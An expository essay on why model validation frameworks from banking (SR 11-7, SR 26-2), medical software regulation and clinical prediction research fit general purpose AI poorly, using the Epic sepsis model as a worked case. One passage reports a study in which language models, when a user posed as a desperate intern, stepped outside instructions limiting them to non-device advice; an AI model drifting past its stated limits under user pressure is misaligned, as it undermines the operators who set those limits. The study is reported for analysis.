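# Why validation frameworks for narrow predictive models strain when applied to general purpose AI

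## What the frameworks ask for and what they take for granted

Model validation means gathering evidence that a system is fit for a stated use. A bank validates the formula that helps decide who gets a loan, and a hospital should validate the software that warns nurses when a patient is deteriorating. Most validation rules and practices developed around narrow predictive models, which turn a fixed set of inputs into one kind of estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default or that a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

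Large language models, the best-known general purpose models, reply in text to any text a person types. They can do many tasks that their developers did not list in advance, and users usually steer them with written instructions. Other companies now build products on general purpose models, which are called foundation models when used this way, and someone has to judge whether those products are fit for use. The most readily available methods for doing so were developed for narrow models, in bank supervision, medical software regulation and clinical research on prediction. The three fields use different terms, but a validator who moved from one to another would recognize most of the steps.

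### Banking: SR 11-7

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Bankers call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number, and it was the standard text for American banks until the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it. The revised guidance keeps the original's three parts of validation.

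The two agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be expert judgments, as long as the output was quantitative. Model risk meant the possible harm from decisions based on wrong or misused output. Even a sound model can cause harm when a bank applies it to a new product or market. The agencies expected risk to rise with a model's complexity, uncertainty about its inputs and assumptions, the size of its potential impact and "broader use".

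One of the three core parts of validation was evaluating conceptual soundness, which means asking whether a model's design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. If a bank uses a model to estimate the chance that a loan applicant will default within two years, a reviewer reads the developers' documents, compares their choice of variables with published research and checks whether the borrowers in the development data resemble the bank's own. The reviewer also runs a sensitivity analysis, changing an applicant's income slightly to see whether the estimate moves slightly too. A large jump suggests that the model is unstable.

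Ongoing monitoring begins when the bank starts using the model. Staff verify that the data feeds and code still function as designed, and they compare the model's estimates with those from another model or data source. The agencies called this comparison "benchmarking", but in AI a "benchmark" usually means a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Staff also study overrides, the cases in which a loan officer rejects the model's answer. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve on the model's answers, often mean that the model needs rebuilding.

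The remaining part, outcomes analysis, compares the model's outputs with what later happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, in which the bank compares forecasts with actual results over a period not used in development. For example, if a trading desk's model forecasts that losses will exceed $10 million on one day in a hundred, the bank should see two or three such days over 250 trading days. If it sees ten, or if they all fall in one month, either the model is flawed or the market doesn't match the conditions it assumes. The agencies required this step even when a model had scored well on data held back during development.

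All of this work was meant to support what the agencies called effective challenge, meaning critical review by people with the skill, independence and standing to force changes. A validator whose bonus depends on the developer lacks the incentive to object. Validators also need enough influence for their objections to be heard, and the agencies suggested checking this by looking for cases where a validation had changed a model or its use.

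SR 11-7 was more flexible than its reputation suggests. A bank could still use a model it was unable to back-test, whether for lack of data or another reason, but the agencies asked it to record the gap, tell senior management and compensate with other controls, such as limits on use. For a model bought from a vendor, they told banks to obtain evidence about its design and testing, to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking if the code was secret, and to check performance against the bank's own outcomes. These allowances were for exceptions, but a system for which nearly every test is unavailable would have to rely on them entirely.

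### Medical software: a definition statement and three questions

The device tradition starts with the maker's stated purpose for a product. Its basic documents come from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) defines its subject, abbreviated SaMD, as software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device. This includes an app that calculates an insulin dose but excludes the program that drives an infusion pump.

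For medical devices, intended use means the manufacturer's objective intent, as shown in the specifications, instructions and other information it provides. IMDRF asks the manufacturer to summarize this in a definition statement that covers how significant the software's output is to a healthcare decision, how serious the patient's situation is, and what the software's core functions are. The first two determine which of four categories the product falls into, with IV having the highest impact.

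| What the output is for | Non-serious situation | Serious situation | Critical situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing clinical decisions | I | I | II |
| Driving the next step in care | I | II | III |
| Treating or diagnosing | II | III | IV |

Software that reads brain scans in acute stroke, where doctors must quickly tell a clot from a bleed, falls in category IV. A phone app that detects interrupted breathing during sleep and sounds a tone to rouse the sleeper falls in category III, the insulin calculator in category II, and a program that stores old blood pressure readings for later review in category I. Under IMDRF's rules, a product meant for several situations takes the highest category that applies. If laypeople will use the software in a serious situation without professional support, the maker should treat the situation as critical. The maker should also reconsider the category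 whenever the definition statement changes. IMDRF called the framework a common vocabulary and stated explicitly that it was not a regulatory classification. IMDRF (2025) has since published a longer document on characterizing medical device software and linking its features to risk.

A later IMDRF text, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted as *Software as a Medical Device (SAMD)* (2017), covers evidence. It sets out three questions, which a sepsis warning score can illustrate.

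1. Valid clinical association: does the output have an accepted or well-founded link to the condition? For the sepsis score, the maker would need literature, guidelines or new studies showing that the measured signs go with sepsis.
2. Analytical validation: does the software process its inputs correctly, and produce accurate, reliable and precise output? Here the maker shows that the program reads the right laboratory values and calculates the score it is supposed to calculate, every time.
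3. Clinical validation: does using that output achieve the intended purpose, in the target population, in the course of care? A correctly calculated score can still fail here if it warns nobody in time.

A maker who could not produce the evidence could change the software or narrow its intended use to what the evidence supported, an approach familiar to banks. Independent review mattered more for software in higher categories.

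This scheme never had much legal force. The FDA stated in the preface that the guidance did not affect what companies had to submit, and it withdrew the guidance on January 7, 2026 (Sheppard Mullin, *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, 2026). In *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD*, McCarty (2026) wrote that the withdrawal appeared to fit a wider relaxation of digital health rules. The three questions are still a good summary of what evidence for a medical prediction tool looks like.

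### Clinical research: validation in stages

Researchers who build clinical prediction models take their standards mostly from methods papers and reporting guidelines. *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* (Mansmann and Ön, 2025) describes validation as establishing that a model works satisfactorily for patients other than those whose data were used to develop it. This is difficult because a model nearly always appears to perform better on its development data. The 2015 TRIPOD statement, *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, attributes this optimism to the way developers select predictors and to overfitting, which happens when there are too few cases for the number of candidate predictors and the model fits chance patterns in the sample.

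Internal validation estimates the size of the optimism using only the original patients. In cross-validation, researchers divide the patients into groups, build the model on all but one group, test it on the group they left out, and repeat until each group has been left out once. In bootstrapping, they draw many simulated samples from the original patients and repeat the modeling in each.

External validation tests a model on new patients, either from the same place at a later time (temporal validation) or from somewhere else (geographic validation). Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, describe the steps, from assembling a high-quality dataset to measuring predictive performance and clinical usefulness. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that one favorable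 external validation cannot establish that a model is "externally valid", because its performance may differ at another hospital or in a later year. They call for repeated tests across many places and over time.

The last step is an impact study, which compares care with the model to care without it, ideally in a randomized trial, to see whether the model changes what clinicians do or how patients fare. A model may predict well without helping anyone, for instance because doctors already knew what it predicts. Impact studies are scarce in at least some fields. *Point of View on Outcome Prediction Models in Post-Stroke Motor Recovery* reports that most models of recovery after stroke have had only a development study, and that validation studies are few and impact studies even fewer.

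### Measuring accuracy

A handful of measures recur in all this work. Suppose a model either raises an alert for a patient or raises none.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition for whom the model raises an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom it raises none. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, which is what a nurse answering the alerts will actually notice. It depends on sensitivity and specificity and also on prevalence, the share of all patients who have the condition:

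positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Many models give a score or a probability before anyone chooses a threshold for alerts. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* distinguishes two qualities of these outputs. Discrimination is the ability to tell patients who will have the outcome from those who will not. Researchers usually report it as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed risk. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 in 100 patients given a 20% risk go on to have the outcome. Researchers need to check both qualities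 because a model can rank patients correctly and still estimate every risk at double its true value.

### A narrow model under test

The Epic sepsis model shows how these frameworks work in practice. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the model in 2018 to calculate a sepsis score for each hospital patient every 15 minutes. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, though its formula was proprietary and hardly anyone outside Epic had checked it.

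In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, using 38,455 adult hospitalizations at their own medical center between December 2018 and October 2019. They checked the model's scores against a definition of sepsis based on public surveillance criteria, diagnosis codes and clinical signs. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations (7%), and the model raised alerts, at a score of 6 or more, in 6,971. Its AUROC was 0.63. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, highlighted that the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct.

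The second of these surprises people who hear that the specificity was 83%, but it follows from the arithmetic. In 10,000 admissions at 7% prevalence, 700 patients have sepsis and 9,300 do not. With a sensitivity of 33%, the model gives alerts for 231 of the 700. With a specificity of 83%, it gives no alert for 7,719 of the 9,300 and false alarms for the other 1,581.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
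|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 231 | 1,581 | 1,812 |
| No alert | 469 | 7,719 | 8,188 |
| Total | 700 | 9,300 | 10,000 |

So 231 of 1,812 alerts are correct, or 12.7%. (The study's unrounded counts give 843 of 6,971, or 12.1%.) A nurse who picked patients at random would be right 7% of the time, so an alert slightly less than doubles the chance of finding a case. False alarms far outnumber true ones because so few patients have sepsis. In a hospital where only 2% of patients had sepsis, the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would have a positive predictive value below 4%.

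The Michigan researchers also counted how often the model flagged a patient whom the clinicians had not already treated in time, a measure closer to impact. It did so for 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. To identify those 183, the hospital would have had to respond to alerts on 18% of all its admissions.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), whose first author also led the Michigan study, suggests three likely reasons the model did badly. One is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects infection already, so a score that rises because of the order gives the doctor little new information. A reviewer of conceptual soundness with access to the list of variables might have caught this before release. The other two are outcome labels that did not match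 clinical reality and a limited ability to carry over to new hospitals, problems that outcomes analysis and external validation are meant to find.

The test was decisive because the task, the inputs and the outcome were all fixed. The model's only task was to predict sepsis. It used the same fields of the health record for every patient, and the record later showed with reasonable accuracy who had developed sepsis. A team with no access to the formula could therefore compare stored scores with charts, and a skeptical team elsewhere could repeat the comparison.

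People disagreed about how well Epic's sepsis model performed, but they could state their disagreements exactly and investigate them by repeating the analysis with another definition or at another hospital. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news item from the university's health policy institute, one of the study's researchers acknowledged that Epic's analysis was not wrong. The two sides had defined the onset of sepsis differently, and Epic had relied on billing codes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the model's AUROC across external validations, from worse than chance to strong. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison that found worse results at hospitals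 with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems and found it better than the first at every site, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. Hospitals still needed to set the alert threshold locally. To catch 60% of cases, one system had to set it at a score of 14 and another at 37, and between 74% and 87% of the alerts were false. As of August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 organizations were still using the original model. The Michigan study had criticized that model four years earlier, but those organizations seem to have lacked the part of effective challenge that the bank regulators called influence.

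### Six assumptions

The back-test, the three device questions and the Michigan table depend on largely the same conditions, which their users seldom need to state. Narrow models meet these conditions imperfectly, as the disagreement over the definition of sepsis shows. General purpose models fall much further short of each one. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), an FDA discussion paper for the agency's outside advisers, covers several of the shortfalls described below.

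- A stated task. The bank regulators wanted development to begin with a clear statement of purpose, and IMDRF's categories are only as good as the maker's definition statement. A general purpose model can do so many things its developer never listed that, as the FDA observed, the bounds of a product's intended use may be hard to confirm.
- A known input distribution, meaning the mix of cases a system meets and how often each kind occurs. The Michigan team could test on every eligible admission over ten months and expect the next ten to look similar. People can type anything at all into a general purpose model, including combinations of facts that nobody met during development.
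- A checkable output. Borrowers default or they repay, and the bank finds out which. A general purpose model writes prose, and several quite different answers to one question may be acceptable while another is right in its first sentence and dangerous in its second.
- An inspectable design. Someone, if only the vendor, can list the variables in a credit model and defend each one. The developers of a generative model typically cannot know everything in their own training data, according to the FDA, and the company that builds a product on the model knows less than they do.
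- A stable version. The first Epic model was a regression with static coefficients, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it, so a test on last year's patients was a test of this year's formula. A general purpose model may change often, on its developer's schedule, and even between changes it can give different outputs for the same input.
- A user who can judge the output. A sepsis alert goes to a clinician who can walk over and examine the patient, and IMDRF counted the user's ability to detect an erroneous output among the things that affect safety. An answer from a general purpose model may go to a layperson who has only its fluency to judge it by.

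A hypothetical hospital illustrates these differences. It wants to offer patients an assistant that answers questions about symptoms and medicines. It buys access to a language model from an outside company, adds written instructions on what the assistant should and should not discuss, and lets patients use it at home through a chat window. The hospital did not build the model, cannot inspect its training data, and does not decide when the model's developer releases a new version.

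Patients usually ask their questions with no clinician in the conversation. One asks whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood pressure tablet. Another asks when to take a statin and mentions in passing that their chest has felt tight since breakfast. A third writes on behalf of a child, mixing two languages, and leaves out the child's age.

Suppose the hospital's validator tries to draw up the Michigan table for 10,000 of these conversations. The columns sort patients by whether they have a condition, but many of these patients are only asking a question. The rows sort patients by whether the model raised an alert, and the assistant doesn't raise alerts. The validator could perhaps count advice to seek urgent care as one, but the table would then have no place for the ibuprofen answer, however wrong it is. Even for the patient with the tight chest, the validator would need to learn what happened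 next, and the hospital may have no record of that if the assistant was reassuring and the patient stayed at home.

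## Deciding whether a framework covers the system

Before choosing tests, a validator has to find out whether a framework applies to the system. The answer determines who can demand evidence and what happens if the evidence is poor. It is rarely in doubt for a credit score but hard to settle for a system that writes prose, and in 2026 American bank regulators dealt with the difficulty by excluding such systems from their framework. In medicine, the answer depends mostly on what the maker claims the product is for.

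### Whether text counts as an estimate

SR 11-7 counted something as a model only if its output was a quantitative estimate. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies kept that condition in the revised guidance, SR 26-2, and tightened the rest of the definition. A model must now be "complex". It must also rest on statistical, economic or financial theory, and mathematical theory no longer qualifies. The agencies explicitly exclude simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet sum, and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

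When a bank's chat assistant answers a customer's question about overdraft fees, its reply is not a quantitative estimate in the ordinary sense, though there is a case for calling it one because of how it is produced. A language model builds its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, often with some randomness. Every reply therefore rests on thousands of numerical estimates, but these are estimates of which token comes next, and nobody at the bank makes a decision based on them.

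Whether a framework covers a system can also depend on how the system is used. Suppose a bank gives the same language model a customer's complaint and asks for the probability that the complaint alleges fraud. The output is a number, and the bank can compare it with what investigators later conclude, much as it would back-test a credit model. The definition is easier to apply to individual uses than to whole systems, which is awkward when one system has hundreds of uses.

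American banks can skip most of this argument because, in a footnote to SR 26-2, the agencies exclude generative AI and agentic AI models from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving." (Generative AI produces text, images or other content. Agentic AI plans and carries out several steps, often with outside tools.) That reason doesn't depend on the form of the output, so the fraud probability appears to be excluded too, although it is plainly quantitative. The guidance still covers traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI, according to the footnote.

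Mixed systems are harder to classify. A bank might have a language model read business plans and score each management team from 1 to 5, then feed the scores into an ordinary regression that estimates the chance of default. The regression is still a model under SR 26-2, and the agencies treat input quality as a source of model risk. The regression's validator would have good reason to ask where the scores come from, even though the guidance does not cover the system that produced them.

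### What SR 26-2 covers and how much force it has

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the revised guidance on April 17, 2026. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank if its models are unusually numerous or complex, or if it does business that community banks traditionally do not. A small bank with a customer chatbot is outside the guidance's main audience because of both its size and its technology.

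OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks, also withdrew several older documents, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and the model risk booklet that OCC examiners had used.

The agencies describe the new text as a set of principles without "enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and they promise that non-compliance will not bring supervisory criticism. This is a smaller retreat from SR 11-7 than it sounds, because SR 11-7 was never law and rules that the agencies adopted in 2021 already told examiners not to criticize a bank merely for departing from guidance. Even so, a bank's model risk team could cite SR 11-7 when a business unit resisted a test, and many teams built their procedures around it. The new text gives those teams weaker support because it opens by ruling out criticism for non-compliance.

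Banks still have legal obligations. The agencies say in another footnote that they may act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor model risk management. A lender that rejects an applicant must give reasons, whatever software helped make the decision. The agencies wrote that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance. The bank therefore must have controls, but it is told very little about what evidence would show that they work.

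SR 26-2 also describes model risk more narrowly than SR 11-7 did, limiting it to the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. If a chatbot gives a customer wrong mortgage advice and the customer loses money, the loss would count as model risk only to the extent that the bank bore it, for instance through a refund or a lawsuit. A hospital that used this definition for its patient assistant would be measuring financial losses when it should be measuring harm to patients.

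OCC (2026), the news release of the same day, said the three agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk, including banks' use of generative and agentic AI. There is no clear sign that they have. In mid-September, PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) still described generative systems as outside federal model risk guidance, and in November the OCC was still referring its examiners to the April text. A request for information would only collect views, and any new standard would come later.

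### What the examiners have instead

Two groups of supervisors have since given their own examiners material to use. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of November 4, announced a framework for evaluating how banks use AI in ordinary business. Its title follows an executive order that the US president signed on September 29 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", described in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC uses the new term for the technologies that the old one covered, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The framework covers the AI that banks already use, whether or not it surpasses human ability.

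The document has sixteen components, from permitted use and data governance to testing and internal audit, grouped under the headings of purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. It also gives an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers. The OCC explains in a footnote that the April principles apply to non-generative, non-agentic AI, and that the new framework is "more applicable" to generative and agentic AI. In effect, the new framework addresses the systems that SR 26-2 leaves out.

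SR 26-2's April definition classifies systems by technique, excluding fixed rules and including complex statistical methods. In November, the OCC told its examiners that a bank may classify its uses of AI by their possible consequences, how much agency the bank has given the AI, and the degree of human oversight. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. Under SR 26-2, that agent would probably not count as a model. The OCC's approach suits general purpose systems better because the same language model can do both trivial and dangerous work.

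However, the framework creates no duties for banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners may use it, and should adjust their work to the importance of each use and the size of the bank. They should not treat AI as a separate risk category. The OCC intends to update the framework regularly.

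Banks will presumably still read the framework closely. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm summary, notes that it offers insight into what examiners may consider. An examiner with sixteen topics in mind will ask about them, and a bank that has not prepared answers will find the examination difficult. Morrison Foerster also report that, under the framework, some model risk principles "may be instructive" for developing, validating and monitoring these systems. A bank can adapt the frequency, breadth and independence of its testing to a system that gives varying outputs or that a vendor keeps updating. This cautiously restores part of what the April footnote removed.

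State supervisors had moved first. On September 16 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released a playbook to help state examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial companies, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. It contains questions, lists of documents to request and risk tiers (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). It also covers generative AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number, not by assets, and the largest national banks answer to the OCC. For most banks, the playbook may therefore matter at least as much as anything from the OCC.

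An examiner may therefore ask an American bank detailed questions about its chatbot, although no federal model risk text describes a satisfactory validation of one.

### Whether the old principles are enough

People who follow bank supervision disagree about how much the April exclusion matters. Some think it matters little because the existing tools extend well enough. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, concedes that the federal guidance stopped short of rules on AI but argues that examiners already have tools for making sure these systems operate safely. The agencies' footnote gives this view some support, since in it they tell banks to rely on their ordinary risk management. So does the content of the guidance, since a bank can write down what a chatbot is for, have independent experts criticize it, limit its use and watch how it performs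 even if its output isn't numerical.

The opposing view is that the agencies have left banks without a standard. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, contends that bankers will have to sort out many AI concerns themselves, especially those about agents. It cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT that found US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps in coverage. The percentage is less informative than it looks because hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021, so almost any later number of lawsuits would be a huge increase. The insurance gaps are a better argument, because a bank that cannot insure a risk has a greater need to know whether its controls are adequate.

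Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that federal banking agencies spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance, while some state attorneys general want Congress to pass legislation that covers it.

Both camps are partly right, because they are talking about different parts of validation. The governance principles apply to generative AI with little change, but the principles about evidence apply poorly. Outcomes analysis, for example, needs an outcome to compare with the model's output, and a paragraph about overdraft fees has no obvious one. If the agencies had left generative AI inside SR 26-2, banks would have had a clear duty to validate it but little idea how. Excluding it, however, weakens effective challenge, which depends on validators having the standing to force changes. Some of that standing came from the guidance, and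 a validator who asks for another month of testing may now hear from the product team that the guidance doesn't apply.

### Canada and the United Kingdom kept AI inside

Other regulators have not followed the American exclusion. In Canada, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published its final Guideline E-23, on model risk management, in September 2025. The guideline takes effect on May 1, 2027, and applies to insurers as well as banks. Its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning methods, and requires only that the method process input data to generate "results". A paragraph of text is a result, whether or not it is also an estimate.

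The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, set out its expectations in Supervisory Statement SS1/23. Since May 17, 2024, they have applied to banks permitted to use internal models to calculate how much capital they must hold. The PRA borrowed much of the wording of SR 11-7 but changed the definition of a model. A model must still be a quantitative method, but its output can be quantitative or qualitative. A language model easily fits this definition because it is a statistical method with a qualitative output.

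| Text | Output a model must produce | Generative AI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (US, 2011) | Quantitative estimates | Not addressed, so open to argument | Replaced April 17, 2026 |
| SR 26-2 (US, 2026) | Quantitative estimates | Excluded by footnote | Current guidance, mainly for banks above $30 billion |
| SS1/23 (UK, 2023) | Quantitative or qualitative output | Covered if it meets the definition | In effect from May 17, 2024 |
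| Guideline E-23 (Canada, 2025) | Results of any kind | Covered as an AI method | Takes effect May 1, 2027 |

A bank that operates in New York, London and Toronto could soon have a customer assistant whose status differs in each place. It may be simplest to apply the strictest treatment everywhere. If banks do this, the American exclusion would change little for the largest international ones.

Under the British and Canadian approach, validators can insist that someone test the assistant, but they must then work out how, as a validator in New York would. Both regulators want validation in proportion to risk, but neither text explains how to check a free-form answer.

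### In medicine, intended use decides

The FDA's authority depends instead on a product's intended use. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing, mitigating or preventing disease. The technique and the form of the output don't matter, so nobody needs to ask whether text is an estimate.

Classifying software by its stated purpose works well for a sepsis score, which has only one plausible purpose, but less well for a general chatbot. Suppose one patient asks a hospital's assistant whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood pressure tablet, and another asks the same question of a general chatbot built on the same foundation model. They may get identical answers. The hospital set up its assistant to answer questions about symptoms and medicines, so the assistant may well be a medical device. The chatbot's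 developer offers it for writing, coding and general questions, and perhaps warns users not to rely on it for medical advice. On that description, the chatbot is not a medical device, even if many people ask it about their medicines.

Even when a product carries a disclaimer, the FDA can infer its intended use from advertising and from the circumstances in which the company distributes it. A developer that promoted its chatbot as a way to check symptoms would therefore weaken its own disclaimer. But a company that says nothing about medicine is in a fairly safe position. As a result, the system with the narrower purpose faces heavier regulation, even though it is easier to test.

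### The exemption for clinical decision support

Some software with a clear medical purpose is exempt as well. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed certain clinical decision support software from the definition of a device. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or sensors.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
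3. It supports or gives recommendations to a healthcare professional.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional need not rely primarily on the software.

In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on how it reads these conditions. The 2022 version excluded software that gave a single specific recommendation from the exemption, which encouraged makers to offer lists of options even when only one was sensible. Under the revised version, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives one recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. This change favors language models, which tend to give direct answers to direct questions.

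The fourth condition is harder for them to meet. A drug interaction checker can show the pharmacist the rule it applied and the study behind it. A language model can write out reasons and cite sources, but its stated reasons may not match the calculation that produced the answer. The pharmacist could still check the sources, which may be enough. The condition also assumes there is time to check, so software meant for emergencies will have difficulty meeting it.

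When a pharmacist asks the hospital's assistant about ibuprofen and a named blood pressure drug, and it describes the interaction and links to the relevant guideline, the assistant has a good claim to the exemption. If a patient at home asks the same question and receives the same text, the exemption is unavailable because a patient is not a healthcare professional. Congress assumed that an expert would stand between the software and the patient.

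That still doesn't make the patient version a device that needs FDA authorization. General educational material about medicines is usually not a device. The FDA also has a longstanding policy of not enforcing device requirements against simple tools that use a symptom checklist to suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. The assistant resembles both, but it also responds to one person's circumstances in words nobody reviewed beforehand. Its status depends on details of purpose and design that the hospital may not have decided yet. A validator would do best to record the status as uncertain and get legal advice, and could suggest that the hospital ask the FDA for its view before launch.

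### When a general model behaves like a device

An intended-use rule assumes that a product will mostly keep to its stated purpose. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether language models do. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 to give only the kind of decision support that the FDA would not treat as a device. Some prompts contained the FDA's criteria alone (they called these single-shot), and others added worked examples (multi-shot). They then presented clinical scenarios about preventive care and emergencies, and judged whether each answer stayed within the criteria.

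With preventive care, all the answers did. In emergencies, single-shot prompts produced device-like advice in 100% of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-3's. The researchers also posed as a "desperate intern", a junior doctor. GPT-4 gave this intern device-like advice in 80% of answers to single-shot prompts and 68% to multi-shot prompts. For Llama-3 the figures were 36% and 76%, so the worked examples in the multi-shot prompts seem to have made its behavior worse.

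The study classified advice as device-like based on its type, not on whether it was wrong. Telling someone how to respond to an emergency may be what a good assistant should do, and a model that refused to help in order to stay outside the FDA's definition could be more dangerous. Both models are also old, and the exact percentages probably don't describe current systems, which follow instructions better. The FDA has also revised its criteria since the study.

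The result still matters to the validator's question because a developer can write a purpose into the instructions, and the system may step outside it when a user describes an emergency or pressures it. The sepsis model could not do this because it could only produce a sepsis score. For a general purpose model, a statement of intended use is partly a prediction about the system's behavior, and someone has to test that prediction before using it to decide which rules apply.

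### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA has begun to consider what it should ask of generative AI devices. On August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public, which has received more than 500 comments. The paper's ideas include a grid for rating risk, tests of general competence, and "clinical confirmation," meaning evidence gathered from real or realistic clinical use after benchmark testing.

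The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Companies don't have to follow its suggestions, and doing so doesn't guarantee that the FDA will accept the resulting evidence. The FDA might turn the ideas into draft guidance, change them in response to comments, or drop them.

The paper also does not address which legal powers the FDA would use. This matters because the agency can regulate only what the statute defines as a device, and Congress has already excluded some software from that definition. Testing for broad medical competence makes sense if the product is a device with a broad medical purpose. It is less clear that the FDA could require such tests of a general chatbot whose developer claims no medical purpose, even if millions of people ask it about their health. Guidance cannot extend the statute, so regulating those chatbots would probably require either a broader reading of intended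 use, which companies might challenge in court, or a new law.

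## Stating what the system is for and what it may do

A validator needs the system's purpose in writing even when no regulator asks for it, because every later test depends on it. The purpose of a sepsis score determines which patients to include, what counts as a correct output and how early an alert must come to be useful. If a hospital describes its assistant only as "helpful with health questions", the validator has no basis for choosing test questions, calling an answer wrong or deciding how many questions are enough.

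Medical device engineers call a product's written requirements its design inputs and use them to set the pass marks for its tests. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's August discussion paper on generative AI devices contains no advice on writing design inputs for a product whose outputs vary. Lenz suggests that this question should come before any discussion of risk or test methods.

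### How a purpose drifts

Users decide what tasks a general purpose model performs, whereas a narrow model's task is chosen by its developer. Patients who have not read the hospital's statement of purpose may paste a laboratory report into its assistant, ask for help with a letter to an insurer, or describe a lump and ask whether it is cancer. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary of the discussion paper, lists features that the FDA thinks make intended use hard to confine. They include open-ended inputs, multiple subtasks, variable outputs, and later changes to the model, its instructions or its guardrails (the filters and rules around it).

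The assistant's purpose can also shift within one conversation. Suppose a patient asks what a blood pressure tablet does, and the assistant explains that it relaxes the blood vessels. The patient mentions feeling dizzy on standing up, and the assistant replies that dizziness is a known side effect. Then the patient asks about skipping tonight's tablet, and the assistant answers that many people with low readings leave out a dose and call their doctor in the morning. That answer is worded as general information, but the patient will probably take it as advice and skip the tablet. A validator who tested only opening questions would miss this shift.

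According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA thinks an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words like "recommend" and "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. Crowell & Moring reported that the agency is therefore considering whether to assess GenAI-enabled devices over realistic conversations.

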